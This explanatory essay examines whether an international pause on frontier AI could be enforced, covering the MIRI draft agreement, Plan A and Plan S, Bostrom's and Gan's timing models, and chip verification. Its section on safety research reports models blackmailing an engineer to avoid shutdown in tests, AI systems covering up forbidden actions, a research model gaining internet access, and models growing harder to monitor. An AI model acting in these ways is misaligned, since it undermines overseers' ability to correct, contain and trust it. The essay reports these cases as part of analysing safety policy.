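# Whether an international pause or ban on frontier AI can be enforced, and how the timing of defection affects its value

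## What a pause or ban would forbid, and who is proposing one

An international pause on frontier AI is a proposed agreement among states, above all the United States and China, to stop developing AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Most advocates worry more about superintelligence than about these systems. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and advocates fear its makers could not control it. No such agreement exists, but researchers have written detailed proposals for one, and in 2026 laboratory leaders and politicians began to discuss parts of the idea.

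A pause is an agreed halt that ends on a planned date or when a set condition is met, while a ban has no planned end. The two are easy to confuse because a condition can take decades to meet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a statement of late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence. The signatories wanted it to last until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it, which makes it a pause by the definition used here.

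Defection means breaking the agreement, either openly, as when a state expels the inspectors and restarts its training runs, or secretly, as when it lets them stay but runs a covert project where they do not look. Verification, which means checking whether parties keep the rules, mostly guards against secret defection. Only enforcement, which means preventing, stopping or punishing a breach, helps against a state that defects openly.

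### What an agreement can freeze

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour by hand. Training gradually adjusts a network's billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well on its training material. The result depends on compute (chips, data centres and electricity), data (text, code, images and problems with known answers) and algorithms (the network's design and training procedure). Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Using a finished model is called inference, and the same chips can do both training and inference.

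Better algorithms and data can substitute for compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year, and that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, was worth around two years of that progress. The effect of an agreement therefore depends heavily on which part of AI development it stops.

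A pause or ban can stop large training runs, which are the easiest target because a frontier run needs thousands of specialised chips. Existing models would stay in service. But researchers could keep finding better algorithms in small experiments, and factories could keep making chips. This would create unused capacity, called an overhang, that would speed progress if the halt broke down.

An agreement can instead limit the growth of compute. In the comments on the announcement of a scenario called Plan A (discussed below), a reader of the AI Futures Project preferred restricting the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve, which the reader thought might gain 15 to 30 years. Another commenter thought that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, scarce chips would slow algorithms too. These are guesses from a comment thread, but the approach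 has a practical advantage, since inspectors would have to count chips rather than decide what a piece of research is for.

The parties can also restrict research itself. That closes the gap that chip limits leave, but it requires controlling what people may study and publish. A participant in the same thread wanted to penalize sharing new machine-learning results, arguing that the field has advanced largely because researchers share their discoveries freely. One of the scenario's authors replied that such rules would have some benefits but would probably also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

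### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that would freeze both large training runs and research. They argue that limiting only one would let capabilities keep rising through the other. MIRI's central claim is that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction.

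Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The council would be small so that it could change the rules quickly, but the agreement is meant to include every country. The proposal estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

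The coalition would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation, a limit low enough that several well-known models of 2025 exceeded it. Medium-sized runs would need approval and monitoring, and small ones would be unrestricted. To verify compliance, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and keep every sizeable cluster in a monitored facility. The chips could still run existing models. The authors considered decommissioning the chips and their supply chain, so that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder version as a compromise between safety, political viability and the usefulness of current AI.

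The research rules cover work that leads toward superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars are exempt. The coalition would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stay outside it, then impose sanctions, and finally disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

The draft sets no end date. It suggests conditions for ending the agreement, including a field of alignment research (the effort to make an AI's goals match what people intend) that has solved its problems reliably for years, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development. Meeting them, it says, could take decades. The draft also lists the agreement's drawbacks: useful AI would go unbuilt, the United States would give up its lead, industry and investors would take losses, inspections could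 leak sensitive information, and an authoritarian government could abuse the powers the agreement creates. It argues that racing is worse on every count that matters, including abuse of power, because a race could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

They say states have to stop before anyone trains a model that can do much of AI research by itself, because after that inspectors would need to control how finished models are used as well as which new ones are trained. They judged their draft technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, in late 2025, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. That warning has become more pressing. In September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, estimated about a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

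### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's US nonprofit, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of a race to superintelligence. On July 9, 2026, it released *AI 2040*, a second scenario, presented as a recommendation to governments and not as a forecast. In it, the United States and China follow "Plan A" to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios for *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

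In the scenario described in *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, each side sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. Most of the world joins by the end of that year. Research resumes in 2030, almost all of it in public view, and developers train steadily more capable systems until 2035, when AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field. The parties then stop raising capabilities for five years and use the AI they have to work on alignment. In 2040 regulators begin to loosen the limits, and developers carefully resume progress towards superintelligence.

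So the plan contains two halts with a managed advance between them, and it lets compute grow rapidly during the advance. The scenario's figures imply that the world stock grows from roughly 280 million H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip) when the deal begins to 60 billion by 2034, an increase of about two hundred times. The plan is for progress to come from bigger data centres rather than cleverer algorithms, because a government can switch off or destroy a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. MIRI's draft also holds algorithms back, but it relies on keeping training small.

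In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues against simply stopping. He says the greatest danger of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse, as arms control agreements have before. He also worries about hidden chips, and that technology will steadily improve and might one day let a university-sized computer train a dangerous system. On this view, the parties have a decade or two to get what they want from the agreement.

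The authors also sketch a longer halt, Plan S. In it, a president declares that nobody should build superintelligence, China agrees, and the parties stop large training runs and outlaw research into better algorithms. Existing models keep running, and the chips freed from training let people use roughly twice as much AI as before. Secret projects appear in many places, but AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower. MIRI wants something close to this, and one of the authors wrote in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The authors rank it below Plan A because they expect even a well-run shutdown to break down within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime.

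The two camps agree on most of what should happen in the first year of a deal. They disagree about how long it could last, and about whether more capable AI would help with alignment or only bring the danger closer. MIRI doubts that early human-level systems would be trustworthy or capable enough to do alignment research.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the Plan A scenario explains at length how governments would see each other's compute and how they could destroy it, but says almost nothing about how they would decide together what to permit. The objection seems fair, since the plan depends on two rivals raising a shared limit in step for years. According to Hamamoto, five of Plan A's authors put the chance that anything like it happens at between 3 and 15 percent, and the chance of an all-out race at between 25 and 50 percent.

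### Why a state might sign and still want to cheat

Suppose the United States and China have both signed, and each can either keep the halt or carry on in secret.

| | China keeps the halt | China carries on in secret |
|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps the halt | Both gain time for safety work, and both give up the benefits of more capable AI | China may overtake unseen, and both countries bear the risk that it loses control of what it builds |
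| The United States carries on in secret | The United States may extend its lead unseen, and both countries bear the risk that it loses control | The race continues, and neither side can see what precautions the other takes |

A government's temptation to cheat in secret depends on what it believes about the technology. If its leaders think they could control a superintelligence, and care most about relative power, cheating looks better to them whatever the other side does. When both sides reason this way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. Leaders who expect a superintelligence to escape anyone's control see a secret project as a danger to their own country, and would gladly hold back if they could be sure the other side was doing the same.

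Scher and colleagues are counting on that second belief to spread. They think leaders who understood the risk would find the political will, since a superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. But a government that is worried enough to sign a deal can still lack the conviction to keep it. A participant in the AI Futures Project's thread made this point about a future in which both governments know of a very efficient algorithm that either could run undetected. The deal would then survive only if each refused to run the algorithm despite knowing that the other could, which takes far more conviction than keeping a deal whose parties can check on each other.

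The two countries would also have different motives. Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten argues that China has a reason to sign that the United States lacks, because China is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would be giving up a lead. But being behind also gives China a motive to cheat, since it could close the gap by continuing development while the United States paused.

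Companies face a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described leaders of American AI as converging on the view that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but said no single laboratory could slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

### Where the politics stand

That report followed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among them. A week later Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*, put the number above 1,300 and joined the members of Congress backing the statement. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for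 slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask for a pause.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the deal with China comes before serious regulation at home, but in August the group suggested that the reverse order might be better. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the American laboratories slows the Chinese ones too. One of the group's options for domestic rules is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Another would restrict which models may do AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. On September 30 Kokotajlo urged a US Senate subcommittee to cut the share of compute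 that leading laboratories use for AI research from around half to about 10 percent.

Some laboratory leaders have spoken publicly about slowing down. Axios reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on July 29 that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI. On September 12 Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". If the laboratories agreed on a shared limit, they would need a measure of capability that all of them accept, and a single test score would be easy to game.

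There is a precedent for a government imposing limits on its own AI companies. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, and the company switched both off for every customer to comply. Anthropic disclosed the order, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). However, the order covered access to finished models, and a pause would have to cover the training of new ones.

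Washington and Beijing have talked more than in earlier years but have not agreed to restrict AI development. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' September summit. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit produced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a plan for an AI dialogue in November, but no major breakthroughs. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. The staged version of MIRI's agreement begins with confidence-building and transparency, so an incident channel could in principle be a first step, though neither government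 has described it as one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. A government that treats its lead as a defence will not readily agree to pause AI development. Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted at the end of November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two leaders plan to meet next at the G20 summit in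 Miami in mid-December.

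## Whether delay makes AI safer

The case for a pause rests on the claim that the same AI would be less dangerous if developers built it later. This would be true only if researchers and governments used the extra time to reduce the danger, and they would have to do so without the more capable systems that the pause forbids.

### What the time is for

Most of the hoped-for benefit of delay comes from alignment research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk from superintelligence very small will take many years of slowdown. The group does not think researchers will know with high confidence within a year or two how to align a superintelligence, even if AI does part of the research. Lifland was responding to a November 30 essay by Dario Amodei, and read it as implying that a slowdown in the United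 States alone could be enough. If the work takes many years, the American lead over China is far too short to cover it, and the two countries would have to slow down together.

A delay could also give people time to improve institutions. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. The institutions that decide whether a system is safe enough to release and who may command it have to work before superintelligence exists. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the sceptical argument that only alignment is worth preparing for, because other preparations will not help if superintelligence is misaligned, and people can use an aligned superintelligence to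 solve whatever problems remain. That seems reasonable for problems that arise only after superintelligence exists, but it does not apply to these institutions.

The third benefit is that an early pause would make a later one possible. Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also gave a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. These figures are one expert's judgments, but the case for an early pause does not depend on the exact numbers. If a laboratory builds a very powerful system and holds it back for safety reasons, someone may steal the system or the techniques for building it. The laboratory then can't keep waiting, even if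 it sees its own models behaving dangerously. Christiano therefore wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress now, until they can protect their weights and research secrets.

### Whether safety researchers need frontier models

A pause could deprive safety researchers of the systems they most need to study. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), includes this effect in a series of models. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he deliberately defines loosely) exists, researchers can only study its precursors and devise techniques that they hope will scale. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. From that point, Bostrom expects weeks to months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate, and very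 little after that.

On that schedule, developers should often hurry to AGI and then pause before deploying it, typically for months or a few years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When a decision-maker can choose both the speed of development and the length of the final pause, the best choice in many of his scenarios is to go faster at first than developers would by default.

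The schedule is an assumption, though there is some evidence that AI can speed up safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Taking one fault at a time, an agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and kept adjusting the method to improve safety scores without losing much general capability. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained.

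This result helps advocates of a pause about as much as it helps Bostrom. Opus 4.8 already exists, and both MIRI's draft and Plan S would leave existing models running, so researchers could use agents like these throughout the pause. But the result may not extend to all alignment work. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can measure, and they distinguish these from tasks whose answers people cannot easily judge, where an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. Aligning a superintelligence probably includes many such tasks. A more capable AI researcher might do better at them, but its work would also be harder for people to check.

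Plan A and MIRI have a similar disagreement over whether to pause before or after AI reaches the level of top experts. Bostrom's argument favours a late pause more than it favours no pause. But a late pause has to begin at the moment Christiano worries about most, when the system is most worth stealing and stopping means giving up the most.

### What waiting costs

Bostrom is also the most prominent current critic of long delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing, so every year of delay means deaths that it could have prevented.

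Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful launch would give everyone the mortality rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 more years of life. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the threshold would be about 33%.

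The answers are less extreme when the launch can be delayed. Suppose the risk today is 50% and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, while about 2.5% of people die of other causes. Waiting is clearly worth it, and remains so for eight or nine years, until the risk falls to about 20% and the relative gain from another year no longer exceeds the 2.5% of people who would die in that time. If the risk had started at 5%, waiting even one year would not have been worth it.

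In Bostrom's fuller models, too, low initial risk favours an immediate launch, higher risk favours waiting, and the best delay is usually under ten years. The delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is quick and achieves little if progress is negligible. Discounting the future at 3% a year lengthens the wait, as does aversion to gambling with one's life, while expecting a much better life after the launch shortens it. The best date also varies between people, since the old and the sick have more to lose by waiting than the young and healthy.

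A person who accepts Bostrom's way of counting can still want a pause of several years, provided they think the risk is high and research reduces it. But his method does not support waiting until the risk is tiny. In the example above, people would launch at a one in five chance that everyone dies. That looks acceptable only because the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom leaves them out on purpose, and he notes that his own 2003 work found that very long delays can be best when future generations count. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to a forum, he emphasised that finding the best timeline overall would mean considering other important factors too.

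A pause would also postpone fewer benefits than the surgery comparison suggests, because people would keep the AI they already have and medicine would keep advancing. By Bostrom's reasoning, good prospects for treating ageing without AGI would justify a much longer wait. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI if people could count on a 90% cut in the rate of age-related decline within five years.

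Some opponents fear that a pause would never end. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that short-run AI progress depends on investment, which in turn depends on momentum, so a pause would scare investors off and AI would then advance only as fast as chips improve. Since chips would still be improving, this argument supports a slow restart more than a permanent halt. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the risk of an extremely long halt low because people are unlikely to forget about such a useful technology. A slow restart would be a real drawback on Bostrom's accounting, but it might be welcome to someone who expects alignment to take decades.

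### Whether it is too early

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is too early to pause. In a conversation published on November 27, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a feedback loop in AI research. In this loop, AI systems find better algorithms that produce better AI systems, which then make further progress on the same chips, perhaps ten years' worth in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

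If full automation is that far off, safety researchers will have many more years to prepare even without an agreement, which weakens the case for stopping immediately but does not eliminate it. A 10% chance of such rapid change within three years would be alarming in almost any other field, and governments could easily need that long to negotiate a pause and set up inspections. Patel says Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a plan that makes sense under either forecast, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence is likely to require a global treaty.

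They also disagreed about how well future AI systems will treat people, and how much it matters that present ones mostly seem nice. Forecasts do not settle that question, but the record of alignment research, discussed below, provides some evidence.

### Whether careful developers would lose their lead

In the essay that Lifland was answering, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they could not.

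Losing the lead is most worrying when one country or company stops alone. Lifland would accept that risk for a while. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

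Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a similar arrangement for companies. A laboratory would stop capability research on terms it set for itself, move the staff to alignment and product work, and start training again if nobody else followed. Irving was responding to Scott Alexander's argument against unilateral pauses, which he thinks fails against this conditional kind. But he says its weakness is that the laboratory would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following, and companies do not usually act on such evidence.

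If both countries keep to a pause, neither loses ground to the other, which is much of the appeal of an international agreement. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much safety each kind of pause would add.

### Gan's model

Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The dangerous period, which he calls the takeoff period, begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. He measures progress through this period with a capability index, F, that runs from 0 to 1. At full speed, the leader spends half its compute on capability research and 5% on safety, and completes the takeoff period in 18 months. Its compute doubles every six months.

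Gan puts the leader's own risk of a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI at 75% if it goes at full speed. Both this figure and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and he describes his figures as inputs to a scenario, not estimates. He also assumes that three quarters of the risk lies in the second half of the capability index, which the leader crosses in the last three months.

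The core of the model is an equation for the hazard, λ. This is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use. This danger accumulates every month, even when nobody is training a new model. The next term is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. In that term, dF/dt is the speed at which capability rises, and k(F) is the danger of each further unit of capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Because e^(−S) multiplies both terms, each extra unit of knowledge cuts both dangers to about 37% of what they were.

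During a pause dF/dt is zero, so the training term disappears. The danger from existing models continues, but shrinks as researchers learn more.

In this model, all the benefit of delay comes from S. Halving the speed of capability growth halves the monthly danger from training but doubles the number of months needed to reach the same level, so the total danger from training is unchanged unless researchers learn something in the meantime. The danger from models already in use also has longer to build up.

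During a year's pause, safety research at the ordinary 5% share adds 0.086 to S each month, or about 1.03 in total. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, the hazard at every later level of capability falls to 36% of what it would have been. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39 over the takeoff period, because 1 − e^(−1.39) = 0.75. The pause reduces that hazard to about 0.49. Existing models add roughly 0.02 during the pause, which brings the total to 0.51 and the probability of catastrophe to 40%.

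The 40% in Gan's model comes from the AI Futures Project, which judged that a strict safety regime, with outside assessors estimating each company's risk and the government capping it, would lower the probability from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumed that a year's pause would have the same effect and chose the value of 0.086 to produce it. His model therefore shows what follows if a year of research lowers the probability as much as the AI Futures Project thinks a strict regime would, but it cannot show that delay makes AI safer.

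With two countries in the model, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If both countries pause for 12 months at the start and keep doing safety research, the figure falls to 27%. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7%, and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. A fourth year only lowers it to 1.5%. These drops are steeper than in the one-year example because developers can move their idle research compute into safety. If they moved all of it, they would learn about 2.2 times as fast as usual under Gan's formula.

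Gan's results depend on what ends the danger. In his main version, he assumes the danger ends for everyone as soon as one country completes the takeoff period, for example because that country uses its AI to protect the world from the other country's AI. He also runs a version in which nobody intervenes and the slower country continues until it also finishes.

| What the countries do | Catastrophe if the danger ends when one country finishes | Catastrophe if both programmes run to completion |
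|---|---|---|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months, without dedicated safety research | 71% | 96% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months, with safety research | 7% | 79% |

The second and third rows show that the reduction in risk depends heavily on how the leader uses the pause. A leader that stops for a year but gives all its compute to customers barely reduces the risk.

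The last row is the most important for an agreement. A 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe if the follower also completes its takeoff period, compared with 7% if a protective intervention prevents this. Gan assumes that the follower builds up safety knowledge at only half the leader's ordinary rate, so it enters the dangerous period poorly prepared. The 7% figure depends on the large assumption that the first country to finish is able and willing to stop every other dangerous project.

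Sharing safety research closes much of this gap. After a 12-month pause by the leader alone, with both programmes running to completion, the probability of catastrophe is 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader ordinarily does, and to 47% if the follower keeps its slower programme but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Countries that paused together but kept their alignment research secret would lose much of the benefit.

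Gan's results also support part of Amodei's objection. In the model, the leader can halt alone for only about 12 months before the follower catches up. If the follower keeps racing, a domestic ceiling on monthly risk raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a domestic rule that laboratories do their research with older models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader near the end, when its models are most dangerous, and let the follower catch up. A mutual pause avoids this if the follower actually stops.

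A slower takeoff makes pauses less effective. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the chance of catastrophe is 87% in a race, 26% with a 24-month mutual pause, and 10% with a 36-month mutual pause.

Gan also assumes that safety research never gets harder, so the third year of a pause reduces the remaining hazard by the same proportion as the first if researchers keep the same share of compute. Bostrom expects the easy discoveries to come first, and if he is right, Gan's figures for the longer pauses are too optimistic. In Gan's model, knowledge gained from today's systems also protects against later, stronger ones.

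### How well safety research has paid off

There is good evidence that researchers can fix a known fault. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude why*, the company's summary, reports that Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done it in the same test.

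*Teaching Claude Why*, the full report by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), compares ways of getting that result. Training older Claude models directly on cases like the test improved their scores on the test, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in the test to about zero, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents explaining how Claude should behave and why also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. At least some safety training therefore carries over to situations it did not cover, as Gan's model requires.

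Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions that their developers had forbidden. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside a network when it produces an answer, now spends much of its effort investigating why.

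Lindsey also describes a safety method that may be losing effectiveness. Developers monitor models partly by reading the reasoning that the models write before they answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model can make an old safety technique less useful, which Gan's equation doesn't capture because S only grows in it. Part of what researchers learn during a pause might therefore stop being useful soon after development resumed.

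The same evidence also supports delay. If models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, a halt would keep the problem from getting worse while researchers looked for a replacement for current monitoring methods. Lindsey's team is working on one that inspects a model's internal activity directly. Over the past year, the team has shifted from a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully to research it expects to matter within about 18 months. Lindsey says a main reason is the safety problems of current models. With fewer new models to investigate, the team might be able to return to the longer project.

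In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current language models pretty well aligned and was still very worried about future ones. He wrote this a year before Lindsey's update, but the two views are compatible. Success with today's models is evidence that alignment research works, though it is still unknown how much of that success will carry over to systems that can outthink the people checking them.

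OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the closest thing to a real trial of delay, though both were very short and neither was meant as an experiment. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on August 18 the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

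OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also started writing safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

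A company can evidently tighten its security and procedures within a few months. But it might have made many of these changes without pausing development, and nobody has measured how much they reduced the risk. The changes are also mostly ways to contain a model that misbehaves, whereas the research that Lifland expects to take many years aims to produce models that would not need containing.

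## Finding, counting and monitoring the chips

In Gan's model, a mutual pause lowers the risk only if the follower stops, so each government needs a way to check on the other. Most proposals start with the chips, because only a few factories can make them.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, divide the work into three tasks (a GPU is the most common type of AI chip). Inspectors have to prevent known chips from being used for forbidden work, bring every newly made chip under the same supervision, and find existing chips that have been hidden. The researchers reviewed eight earlier proposals and asked whether each task stays feasible as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Yet the earlier proposals include fifteen kinds of measure for supervising known chips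 and only eight for finding hidden ones.

Their analysis covers only technical feasibility. It assumes that governments carry out the measures and does not consider legal, commercial or sovereignty constraints, any of which could block a technically feasible inspection.

### Supervising the known chips

At the start of an agreement, each state would declare its AI chips and gather them into a limited number of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten would give inspectors continuous physical access, at least at first, and would add tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic from outside the chips. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check the declared results. If doubts remained, the operator would switch the chips off and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Wasil and colleagues, in *Verification methods for international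 AI agreements* (2024), would also send inspectors to the developers to interview staff and audit training records and possibly code.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a regime like this would be enough, mainly because, as a last resort, an operator can cut the power to all the chips from a single point once they are in one building. A lower compute threshold does not weaken the regime much, since inspectors monitor each chip individually, but it does make the work more expensive.

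But the last resort is disruptive in an agreement that is supposed to leave existing models running. Whenever inspectors were unsure about a site, governments would have to either accept the uncertainty or turn off services that people use. Inspectors would have plenty of reason to be unsure, because training and ordinary use can look alike. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model being trained spends much of the time producing answers, just as it would for a customer. It is therefore far harder to check that a data centre is doing only permitted work than to check that it is idle.

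Some of the tools for the harder check exist. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes two. Platform attestation lets an outsider verify that a processor is, for example, a genuine Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. Confidential computing builds on this by creating a sealed area inside the processor where outsiders can verify what code runs. Both depend on trusting the chip and therefore its manufacturer. That may be acceptable to a bank renting an American server, but the Chinese government would have to trust Nvidia, and the US government would have to trust Huawei.

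*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by MIRI, proposes a way around this problem. Taps on a data centre's network would record traffic between the servers. A separate evaluation environment would analyse the recordings and give the inspecting country only a report in a format agreed beforehand, to keep the operator's secrets private. Neither country would need to trust the other's digital hardware, because both could repeat the computations, cross-check the results and physically watch the equipment. The system could be retrofitted to existing data centres, but its designer calls it a working draft in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and invites readers to find mistakes.

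A more ambitious tool, a chip that could recognise a forbidden workload and report or block it, would be very useful, but MIRI's researchers expect such mechanisms to take years to develop and secure. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology Plan A needs would take one to two years. The field that would have to build it is small. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya calls verification an "orphaned problem" that many influential people have noticed but few have worked on together, and describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley that discussed a first workable product.

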